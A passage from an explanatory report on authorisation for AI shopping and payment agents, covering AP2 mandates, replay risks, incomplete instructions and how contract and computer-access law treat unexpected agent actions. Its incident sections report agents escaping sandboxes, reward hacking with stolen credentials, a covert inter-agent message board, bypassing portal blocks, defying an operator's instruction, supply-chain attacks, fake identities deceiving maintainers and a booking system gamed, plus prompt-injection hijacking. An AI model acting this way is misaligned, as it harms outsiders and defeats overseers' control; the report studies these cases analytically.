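Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly covers an earlier step, in which a merchant checks whether the program visiting its site is a genuine shopping agent. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, a comparison of payment protocols with no named author, Visa's protocol uses HTTP message signatures and Web Bot Auth, whereas AP2 conveys what the user authorised and under what conditions. An airline could use both, first recognising the agent and then checking its mandates.

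Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is closer to AP2's mandates. It is meant to give the parties to a payment a signed record of what the customer approved, which they can compare with what the agent bought. Despite the name, this comparison can't fully verify what the customer intended.

### Using the same mandate twice

AP2's closed mandates protect well against replay. Each refers to one order, so a thief who copies the mandate for the Tokyo flights can't use it to buy a television. The airline only has to avoid fulfilling the same order twice.

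An open mandate is harder to protect because the customer signs it before anyone knows which order it will authorise. AP2 has a rule against presenting an open mandate again until the agent has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. Without this rule, one approval could cover several purchases.

The rule works only if the agent follows it, but the specification describes an agent as a potential attacker. A hijacked agent could send the same open mandate to two airlines on the same night, with a different closed mandate for each. Both airlines would find valid signatures, a correct hash and a fare below $1,800. Neither would know about the other, so the customer could end up with four tickets.

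The credential provider is better placed to stop this because it receives both payment requests. It would have to record that it had honoured the open mandate, then refuse the second request. If the mandate allowed payment through two providers, they would need to share that record.

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter arrangement for this kind of problem. The control system reserves the money, then issues a credential for one exact transaction, and the payment system uses up that credential when the money moves. Blackburn and colleagues are executives at ChainIT, which sells the system. The paper also gives examples from payments without AI, such as a wire transfer to a bank account that changed after somebody approved the invoice.

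Context can also go missing without any copying. AP2 lets an agent reveal only the conditions that a verifier needs, which protects the customer's privacy. In the current version, the agent works out which conditions those are. If a hijacked agent withheld the condition about travel dates, the airline could refuse the order only if it noticed that something was missing.

The hash connects the payment to the order, but not to the conversation that led to them. If a hostile page changed the agent's understanding before step 1, every later check could still succeed. The customer's best chance of catching the mistake would be to read the confirmation screen carefully.

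### What a signature shows about intent

AP2's introduction presents "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" as one of its principles. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that transactions need firm proof of intent because a language model's output is ambiguous. A sceptic can accept every signature in the protocol and still deny that it proves intent:

1. A receiving system can check an action only against statements that somebody has recorded.
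2. Recorded statements leave out part of what the principal wants.
3. The agent often writes the statement or translates it into the form that the receiver checks.
4. Therefore, a protocol can verify that an action is consistent with a statement, but not that the principal intended the action.

The first premise needs a small qualification, because an airline can also consider a customer's past behaviour. A first-class ticket might look odd for somebody who has always flown economy. Her history is often useful evidence of what she wants, but it only supports a guess, which may be wrong if she is celebrating her mother's birthday, and a signature can't verify that guess.

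The second premise is familiar from the economics of *incomplete contracts*. People can't list everything that might happen, and writing down even the likely cases takes time. Some facts are visible to both parties but hard to prove to an outsider. The customer and the travel company might agree that a 40-minute connection is too short for her mother, but a card network has no practical way to check this unless somebody has turned it into a condition.

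Oliver Hart and other economists concluded that when a contract is incomplete, it matters a great deal who has the right to decide what it leaves open. AP2 and AAuth both leave the original instruction incomplete, but they give this right to different parties. In AP2, the agent decides everything the customer's conditions don't cover when she is absent, but she makes the final decision when she is present. In AAuth, the person server decides or asks the user.

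The conclusion holds without the third premise, since even a statement the customer wrote herself would leave things out, but the third premise makes the problem worse. AP2 says the shopping agent assembles the mandates after determining what the user wants, and leaves how it does so out of scope. McGuinness also leaves out of scope how the agent produces its structured description. In AAuth, the agent writes the first draft of the mission.

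A customer can therefore validly sign a mistake. Suppose she types "6/5" for 6 May and the agent reads it as 5 June. The confirmation screen shows 5 June, but she is tired and approves it. The airline now has cryptographic proof that she authorised the wrong date. If she complains, the record will show that the agent and the airline followed her signed conditions.

The sceptical conclusion is right, but signed mandates are still useful. They can show that a customer's key was used to approve certain conditions, that an agent chose a particular order and that the merchant offered it on those terms. This protects the customer against an agent that later exceeds her budget, and the merchant against a customer who falsely denies her approval. It would be more accurate to call these mandates proof of approved conditions than proof of intent.

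### Tasks that leave little unsaid

An instruction captures the customer's intention much more closely for some purchases than for others. AP2's documentation gives the example of buying a particular pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. If the mandate also specifies the size, seller, delivery address and deadline, an agent has few ways to follow it and still disappoint the customer. But the customer may have bought the shoes elsewhere in the meantime, which is one reason to give the mandate an early expiry time.

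Another of its examples is much less complete. A user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can count the tickets and check the price, but "close" needs a definition. AP2 lets developers add new kinds of condition if they specify a data format and a method for evaluating the condition. The agent could list acceptable seating blocks, but somebody has to choose them. If the mandate contains only the number of tickets and the price, any two tickets within the budget will satisfy it, however far they are from the stage.

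The important measure of a mandate is how many bad purchases would pass the check, which depends less on the mandate's length than on which conditions it contains. A product code can rule out thousands of wrong shoes, but ordinary software may be able to rule out almost nothing from three paragraphs about a relaxing holiday.

The Japan trip starts as a broad task and becomes a set of narrow ones once the customer has approved an itinerary. One mandate can then name the exact flight, and another can name the hotel, room and nights. Each seller can check its own part almost completely. The remaining errors are in how the parts fit together. If the flight lands on the 9th and the hotel booking starts on the 8th, both purchases may match their mandates, and neither the airline nor the hotel can see the wasted night.

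Here AAuth's person server has an advantage over separate payment mandates. It has the description of the whole trip and a log of the agent's requests, so it could detect the mismatch. It would still need the relevant dates and a person or program that can compare them.

### Asking the customer again

The most direct way to resolve an incomplete instruction is to ask the person who gave it. AP2 lets a merchant bring the user back if it isn't sure it can meet her needs, for instance because she didn't ask for a specific product. AAuth's person server can consult the customer whenever a request doesn't clearly fit the mission.

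The customer's fresh approval is also just a recorded statement, but she gives it after the agent has found a real flight or hotel. Judging that one option is easier than foreseeing every unsuitable hotel in Kyoto, and a photograph of a steep staircase may remind her of something she forgot to say. Her approval can therefore bring the record much closer to what she wants.

Asking the user to confirm a purchase works only if she sees the facts that matter and the order she approves is the one that goes through. AP2's hash meets the second condition. The first depends on the confirmation screen, which may show a hotel's name and price without mentioning its stairs. Frequent confirmation requests would also remove much of the benefit of using an agent, so somebody has to decide which purchases require them.

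Even a careful customer can't judge options she never sees. If the travel company's agent offers only the $190 hotel, she may happily approve and sign an order that matches the mandate and fits her budget. She would need a list of the hotels the agent considered to discover that the company passed over an equally suitable one for $170. AP2's mandates and receipts cover the hotel she booked, and AAuth's log would include the cheaper one only if the company's own agent reported it.

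## Valid actions that nobody expected

An AI travel agent that books the more expensive of two suitable hotels breaks no written rule. Komaitis called this kind of action "technically authorized but operationally unexpected". An action can pass or fail each of five separate tests, and his phrase covers only some of the combinations.

| Test | Question | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Does the request follow the service's format? | Ordinary software |
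| Credential | Does the credential verify, and is it still in force? | Ordinary software |
| Scope | Does the grant cover this operation, resource and amount? | Ordinary software, if somebody wrote the limits down |
| Mission | Does the action serve the recorded task? | A person or a model, using judgement |
| Approval | Would the principal have agreed, knowing the facts? | The principal, sometimes only afterwards |

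An action is *technically valid* if it passes the form, credential and scope tests, all of which existing protocols can settle. AAuth's person server attempts the mission test, but two such servers could produce different results for the same action. No protocol settles the approval test, although a system can ask the principal.

The tests are ordered by how much knowledge they require, but an action can fail an earlier test and pass a later one. If the purchasing agent orders urgently needed paper at 12:01 with a token that expired at noon, the order fails the credential test even though the office manager would have approved it. The order that restocks a full cupboard passes the first four tests and fails the last.

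It also matters who didn't expect the action. An order for forty cartons might surprise the supplier even though the firm, which is moving to a bigger office, asked for exactly that. Or monthly orders that look regular to the supplier might surprise only the firm, when it finds they have overfilled the cupboard.

### A $480 order with a contract attached

Suppose the supplier sells a paper plan. The first delivery costs $480, and anyone who orders it also agrees to eleven more monthly deliveries at the same price. After that, the plan renews for another year unless the customer cancels. The firm's agent orders the plan using the structured grant described earlier, which covers printer paper up to $500 an order.

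The order is in the supplier's format, the token verifies, the product is printer paper and the total is below $500. A policy that also keeps a running total accepts it, because the agent has bought nothing else this month. The same policy would accept the next two deliveries.

The firm now owes 12 × $480 = $5,760 over the year. Its grant to the agent ends on 30 November 2026, which prevents new orders but doesn't cancel a contract the agent has already made.

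Even the mission test is hard to decide, because a monthly $480 delivery fits the wording of the firm's instruction fairly well. The office manager would probably still object, because she allowed the agent to spend the money in any month when the office needed paper, and the agent committed it a year ahead.

The firm could add a condition against recurring commitments so that software would refuse the plan next time. But the next surprise might be a discount that obliges the firm to buy from nobody else. The renewal case is awkward because the supplier's system has the decisive fact, the renewal terms the supplier wrote, but no record of whether this customer wants them.

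### Five explanations for one request

The agent could have come to order the plan in at least five ways, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Cause | How it could lead to the order | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| An unforeseen but good solution | The plan is the cheapest way to buy paper the office will need anyway | Keep the plan |
| A misread instruction | The agent takes "up to $500 a month" as a request for a monthly purchase | Cancel and reword the instruction |
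| An injected instruction | Hidden text on a web page tells automated buyers to choose the plan | Cancel and keep the agent away from the page |
| A stolen credential | A thief who earns commission on new plans places the order | Revoke the credential |
| An agent pursuing something its operator did not want | The agent has learned to close tasks for good, whatever that costs | Stop using the agent |

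The supplier receives an account number, a product code, a price and a token. None of these fields records why the agent, or a thief, chose the product, so a check that uses only the contents of the request must give the same result in all five cases. If the token is tied to a key, the thief needs the key as well.

This can be put in terms of probability. Write *r* for the request. The odds that a thief sent it, compared with the genuine agent, are:

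odds after seeing *r* = odds before × P(*r* | thief) / P(*r* | genuine agent)

If thieves and genuine agents order the plan equally often, the fraction is 1, and a supplier that thought one order in a thousand came from a thief should still think so. If thieves choose the plan five times as often as genuine agents do, its estimate should rise to about five in a thousand, which is still a weak reason to refuse a customer. To judge the order better, the supplier needs evidence from outside the request or some idea of how often each cause occurs.

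Injected instructions can be especially hard to tell from the user's own wishes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test in which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation exploited conventional security flaws and hijacked ChatGPT Agent in a combined attack. The attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an outsider control the computer systems open to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where she had logged in.

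#### When the developer can't tell either

Anthropic has reason to doubt that an agent's own explanation would settle the matter. It studied four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no Internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. In July 2026 it reported that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. The models had written this in their reasoning.

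Anthropic later withdrew that explanation as too strong. It re-ran one model, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in the incident and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

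Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name and the model could reach it. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its behaviour looks more like misreading an instruction, whereas Mythos 5's looks more like pursuing something its operator did not want.

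Both models had attacked outsiders during similar exercises. To tell the causes apart, Anthropic had to read complete transcripts, repeat parts of the runs and examine activity inside the models, and its evidence about their internal states was still weak. A paper supplier cannot do any of these things for a customer's agent.

### The incidents of 2026

The five tests can be applied to real agent actions from several incidents disclosed in 2026. All the requests below passed the test of form, because the services could not have processed them otherwise.

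| Incident | What the operator had authorised | Checks that passed | Checks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Attacks on test targets inside an isolated environment | Credential, though it belonged to other people | Scope, mission, approval |
| OpenAI agent at the Medicare portal, June | Looking up statistics | Mission, broadly | Scope, approval |
| OpenAI model posting to GitHub | Posting results only to Slack | Apparently all the checks at GitHub | The sandbox's limits, mission, approval |
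| GPT-6 Astra in simulations | A cybersecurity exercise | None that were real, since the services were simulated | Scope, mission, approval |

Two of these incidents, the Hugging Face break-in and the Astra simulations, came from tests of hacking ability with the usual safeguards switched off. A supplier can't use figures from such tests to estimate how many shopping agents will misbehave. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in one such test could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and standing instructions of the ordinary ChatGPT product.

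#### Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in (August 2026) describes a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents could fetch software packages through an internal service but were not supposed to reach the Internet. They reached it through a previously unknown flaw in that service.

They then found publicly exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. They used these and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to widen their access in stages. Between 10 and 13 July they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

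The agents were looking for the test's answers. OpenAI calls this *reward hacking*, which means finding an unintended way to earn a good score. Some tasks may have been impossible, since 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). He described it as fairly cautious and said it was mapping out what it could do.

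Komaitis drew his question about authorised but unexpected actions from this incident, which is a reasonable basis for it. The stolen credentials passed verification, and the agents used public documentation and open interfaces. A log of their early requests would have shown accepted credentials being used for things that user accounts can do.

But the incident doesn't fit Komaitis's own description. The accounts' owners had not lent their credentials to anybody, and no user's account included permission to access Hugging Face's production servers. OpenAI hadn't authorised the agent to leave the test environment either. This was an unauthorised break-in by an unusual intruder, and the familiar defences of withdrawing exposed credentials, repairing flaws and separating systems from one another apply to it. Komaitis wrote in July, before OpenAI published its full report, though he already knew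 that the agent had exploited a vulnerability. His question is still a good one, but it needs a better example.

#### The message board

OpenAI's report describes a valid action that nobody expected. In May, two months before the break-in, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not access. It guessed that agents elsewhere might have the file, so it used the package service to leave them a note that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, and eventually they were using the service as a message board.

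OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for this service so they could download packages. The agents used it to build the board without exploiting any flaw, because the service also allowed them to write files. OpenAI had never expected them to use those files to exchange messages.

A narrower grant might have prevented this, since an agent that only needs to download packages doesn't need write access. "Within scope" means within the limits somebody set, which may be much wider than the job requires.

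The board also shows why a receiving system shouldn't dismiss a valid action because it seems harmless. Agents later used the board to share ways of getting onto the Internet, and in July one agent posted 14 Hugging Face users' credentials on it. OpenAI's staff had linked unusual network activity to the board on 27 June, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

#### The Medicare portal

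On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines visited an Australian government portal that publishes Medicare statistics. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal blocked some of the agent's requests and the agent got around the blocks. It reached non-public files. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that it also wrote files to an internal server. Both OpenAI and the government say they have found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

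OpenAI says the activity arose in an internal evaluation, that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it learned of them in August. It notified the government on 10 September, and the prime minister made the case public later that month. Less is known about this incident than about the Hugging Face one, because the public account comes mostly from statements by ministers and a company spokesperson. The date is also in dispute. National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* gives 18 July, and also reports a minister's statement that OpenAI had shared details of a vulnerability the agent found.

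Anyone can read a public portal's statistics without a credential, so the important test here is scope. The portal's refusals marked the limit of what a visitor could see, and the agent went past it. The agent was still looking for health statistics, as its task required, so the action would probably have passed if the mission test were the only check, even though nobody had the right to grant the access it used.

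The agent's models may also have visited three other Australian government websites. The deputy prime minister said those visits appeared to be "entirely normal" and involved only public information. An operator's name at the top of a request would therefore not have reliably shown which website had a problem.

#### The post on GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that worked on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but the competition's instructions were to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the competition's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that kept it off the Internet, then posted its work publicly.

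From GitHub's side, this was close to an ideal submission. The project invites anyone to propose changes, and other competitors found the work useful enough to cite in several later record entries. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but people had already read it, so closing it could not undo the disclosure. Inside OpenAI, the same action had violated both the sandbox restrictions and a direct instruction.

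GitHub could not have detected either. A receiving system can run its checks correctly on an action that became unauthorised at another boundary, whose records it has no access to.

The cause is not obvious. The model may have misread which instruction took priority, or it may have treated the competition's rules as the real task. In effect, text written by outsiders overrode the operator's order, as in an injection attack, although nobody was attacking. This resembles the confused deputy problem, with the competition's rules in place of the user's file name.

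OpenAI also notes that each step a long-running model takes can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. A running total detects this when the harm is financial, as with the three $200 orders, but it is harder to define a total for a series of small steps towards somebody's private files.

In a later replay with new monitoring, one of OpenAI's models searched for a missing resource. It connected without good reason to its user's other machines, and the system allowed it. It also tried to connect to other employees' machines, but failed. Its behaviour was much the same in both cases, but only the connections to its own user's machines were technically valid.

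#### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured how often models go beyond their assignment by running *supply-chain attacks*, which plant harmful code in software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI found that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

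Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that AISI chose difficult cybersecurity challenges that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and made it look as if Internet access had been left available by accident. Other models simulated the responses to everything Astra did, so no real service checked a credential and no real project received any code. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

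Astra often requested permission before it attacked, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval even when its reasoning included the observation that the reply was probably automated. The reply was arguably a form of permission, especially in a hacking exercise. AISI also tried stricter instructions that confined the exercise to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated Internet targets outside that list, which is much harder to defend.

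AISI's paper, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), gives reasons why the rates could be too low or unrepresentative. Some runs ran out of budget before the model could get further, so longer runs might have produced more attacks. The researchers classified the stages by hand afterwards, and GPT-5.5 had fewer runs than the others. The main difficulty is that a model may behave differently if it notices that it is in a simulation.

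In its own tests, however, OpenAI found Astra significantly more resistant to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. Both results can be right, since a model may behave better on everyday jobs and worse when it is stuck on a hacking exercise with an apparent way out.

AISI had seen similar conduct outside a simulation in a July test, when it gave agents real Internet access and some acted against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, though the researchers traced them to a few connected behaviours. The models created false GitHub identities and tried to deceive software maintainers.

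GitHub confirmed that this broke its terms of service. But its software lets anyone create an account and post a comment, and the login for a false identity verifies like any other. Much of the preparation for such an attack can therefore be technically valid, even when its purpose is illegitimate.

### Accepted and allowed

In the closest real parallel to the paper contract, an Australian user's AI assistant changed entries in a gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym permits. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security and intelligence agency, responded with an advisory in August. ASD (2026) calls the behaviour *specification gaming*, meaning that the agent achieved what the user had asked for in a way she hadn't approved.

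eSecurity Planet's *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member* describes an agent that had been given an ordinary errand, not a hacking exercise. The article attributes the member's removal to an existing weakness in the system's access controls. The software accepted changes that the gym's rules forbade.

Whether the agent acted within scope is better judged by what the service's owner had agreed to let this user do. By that standard, the gym's customer had no authority to remove somebody else from a waiting list, so the agent couldn't get that authority from her. If scope depended only on whether the server accepted the request, the agent would have acted within scope, but so would any break-in that worked, including every request that succeeded at Hugging Face.

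The paper plan is different because the supplier offers it to every customer, the firm's grant covers buying paper, and the agent can order it without exploiting a weakness. It is a true case of a valid action that nobody expected, like the May message board. Such cases may well be more common than the public record suggests, because a firm that finds an unwanted contract has little reason to report it as a security incident.

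Later reports add little that can be placed on the ladder. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentions an "AI-powered hack" that had disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days, but doesn't say whether criminals used AI as a tool or whether an agent went beyond what its operator had authorised.

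## How law and markets treat valid but mistaken actions

If the firm refuses to pay for the other eleven deliveries of paper, the supplier may sue, and a judge must then decide whether the agent's order binds the firm. For decades, conventional software has placed orders that its owners regretted, so courts, legislators and stock exchanges already have ways of handling such orders. They rely mainly on four kinds of fact: how far the action departed from normal, what the other party knew, what the programmer knew, and what the parties had agreed beforehand.

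### A sale at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is probably the best-known judgment on contracts that two programs made with each other. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used software to trade on it. In April 2017 their systems interacted as follows:

1. Quoine changed some passwords but didn't update every system that used them. Its program for copying prices from other exchanges stopped working, so there were soon very few offers to trade ether for bitcoin.
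2. Quoine's software then treated two customers who had borrowed to trade as short of collateral. It automatically bought ether with their bitcoin at the best price on offer.
3. B2C2's program had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, for times when it found too few offers to calculate a normal price. It sold about 309 ether at roughly that price, when the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

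B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although completed orders were irreversible under its terms. B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine's defence relied heavily on *unilateral mistake*, a doctrine that can undo a contract when one party is mistaken and the other knows it. The Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide how the doctrine applies when no person on either side was thinking about the trade. According to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major Judgment in Cryptocurrency Case Handed Down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), a majority of four judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades.

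Both programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. The majority therefore looked to the programmer's knowledge. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains that the defence succeeds if the programmer knew, or is treated as having known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer his program made, and acted to take advantage of that mistake. The relevant period runs from the writing of the program until the contract is formed, so a programmer who notices the other side's error later and leaves the program running to exploit it can also lose. *Algorithmic Contracts*, a Singapore Law Review article, reports that the court found B2C2 had not contemplated any such mistake.

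The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have set a contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have found it obvious that a fundamental error had occurred. On this view, the price is strong evidence, and it doesn't matter what the programmer was thinking when he typed 10.

The majority's test works well against traps. Suppose the supplier lists a single ream of paper at $480, hoping careless agents will mistake this for the price of a pallet. No informed buyer would accept, and the supplier's programmer knows this and set the price to exploit the mistake. The paper plan is different because some customers want it. Even if the supplier knew that a third of the agents ordering the plan had misunderstood it, mistaken buyers would not be the only ones accepting it.

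The test works less well for agents when a language model makes the odd decision. B2C2's programmer had chosen the fallback price, so the judges could examine why, but nobody chose to have the firm's agent sign a year-long contract. The trial judge in Quoine's case expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence that could be said to have a mind of its own. Until that happens, a court that looks only for a programmer's knowledge will usually find none and let the contract stand.

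### When the other party should have known

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, wrote its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) with less predictable software in mind. It defines an automated system as one that can carry out actions without a person having to review them or intervene, whether or not the system is deterministic. According to the UN Information Service (2024), the model law is meant to support automation in international contracts, including the use of AI and transactions between machines. A model law is a template that has no force until a country enacts it.

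Article 7 determines whose action it is. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding this; otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The purchasing agent's order would therefore be the firm's, even if another company had written the software. The Japan trip is less clear, because the customer and the travel company could each claim that the other was using the agent.

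Article 8 then limits what the other party can do with an unexpected action. In substance, the other party may not rely on it if both of these conditions hold in the circumstances:

- The party to whom the action belongs could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

Suppose the firm has bought four cartons a month for three years and its agent orders forty cartons. Under article 8, the supplier couldn't hold the firm to the order if the firm had no reason to expect it and the supplier's records made that fairly obvious. If the firm were a new customer, the supplier would have no earlier orders to compare this one with, and the firm would probably have to pay. Unlike the majority's test in Singapore, article 8 doesn't require anybody to have set out to exploit a mistake.

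A judge can apply both conditions without finding out why the model chose forty cartons. This is a considerable advantage because, according to a UNCITRAL working paper (2024), it may be hard to explain what an autonomous system did or to trace its output to the will of a particular party.

The first condition could become harder to satisfy as agents become more common. Anyone who runs an agent knows that it sometimes makes mistakes, so a supplier could argue that the firm should have expected some bad orders, and the firm would reply that it expected occasional errors but not this one. Article 8 will protect almost nobody who uses a language model if courts accept the supplier's argument, but operators will have less reason to supervise their agents if courts accept the firm's too readily. Courts will probably have to consider how common that kind of error is and whether the operator could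 cheaply have prevented it.

### Errors made by people and errors made by agents

American law has recognised contracts between programs for more than 25 years. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has enacted, lets "electronic agents" form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed their actions. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court can't reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Under either statute, the firm can't get out of the paper plan merely by saying that nobody looked at the order.

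UETA lets an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent cancel the result if the agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake. She must promptly report the error, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have benefited from it. The typical case is someone who types 100 instead of 10 on a website with no confirmation page.

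The rule protects people who make errors when dealing with machines, but when an agent is involved, the machine usually makes the error. If the firm's agent orders forty cartons by itself, no individual made an error in dealing with the supplier's system. The customer whose "6/5" the travel company's agent misread is closer to the rule's typical case. But the confirmation screen gave her an opportunity to correct the date, so it makes it harder for her to cancel as well as making her approval easier to prove.

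UETA also covers cases where two parties agree to use a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it. The party that followed it may avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by doing the same. Suppose the firm and the supplier agree that both will compare each order with the usual quantity, but only the firm does. If the supplier's check would have caught an error in the transmitted order, the firm has a statutory reason to reject the order. Courts decide other cases under the ordinary law of mistake.

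### Whether a user can let an agent in

Contract law decides whether an order binds the firm, while computer-access law decides whether someone broke the law by entering a system. These questions are separate because an agent can enter a system lawfully and make a bad purchase, or enter it unlawfully without buying anything.

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law from 1986. It forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court narrowed the second phrase in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, was allowed to use a law-enforcement database only for police work, but he looked up a licence plate in it in return for money. The Court ruled 6–3 that he hadn't violated the CFAA. It held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering files, folders or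 databases that are off limits to him, not by using permitted ones for a bad purpose.

Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* describes this as a "gates-up-or-down" analysis. By the tests for agent actions given earlier, Van Buren's search was within scope but failed the mission test, and only scope mattered under the statute. The Court did not decide whether a gate must be technical or whether a contract or policy can also close it. That question matters for the gym's booking system, where only the gym's rules forbade the AI assistant's changes.

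#### The appeal ruling in Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, disagree about whether a customer can authorize an agent to use a site that has refused it access. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products wouldn't have permission to use the store. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law.

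In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier case about a company that accessed Facebook with users' permission. According to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, she concluded from that case that Amazon's cease-and-desist letter had ended any right of access Perplexity could claim through its users.

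On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Its reasoning depended on how the browser works. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the user's own browser communicates with Amazon, while the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

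The judges read "access" as "entering a computer system itself", according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). They also noted that the CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person. The assistant is a tool, so the user, not the assistant, accessed Amazon's computers. The judges worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, and they applied the *rule of lenity*, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

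The ruling doesn't establish that a user's permission overrides a site's refusal. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying that they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents and had not decided whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In a comment on McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. He also expects courts to look more closely at how an agent's provider helps its users, because at some undefined point that help could make the provider the party that legally acts.

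On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (Yona, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeal judges something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

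At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had trimmed the complaint but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The case is therefore still at an early stage. The August ruling depends on the path the data took, so another version of the same product could lead to a different result if its requests came from the provider's servers.

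#### Access that nobody intended

According to Stockopedia, one of the judges asked during the appeal, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The ruling avoided the question by attributing access to the user. That is reasonable when she has told the agent to shop at that site, but much less convincing when the agent does something she never imagined.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent for statistics and the agent accesses non-public files, as OpenAI's agent did at the Medicare portal. The agent can't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) because it isn't a person. The researcher may not have violated it either, because she didn't intentionally access those files, and the agent's developer didn't know about the task. A court could find that none of the three is liable under the CFAA, even though a person who did the same thing deliberately would probably have violated it. The portal's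 owner might still have a negligence claim, which doesn't require that anyone intended the intrusion.

### How stock exchanges cancel trades

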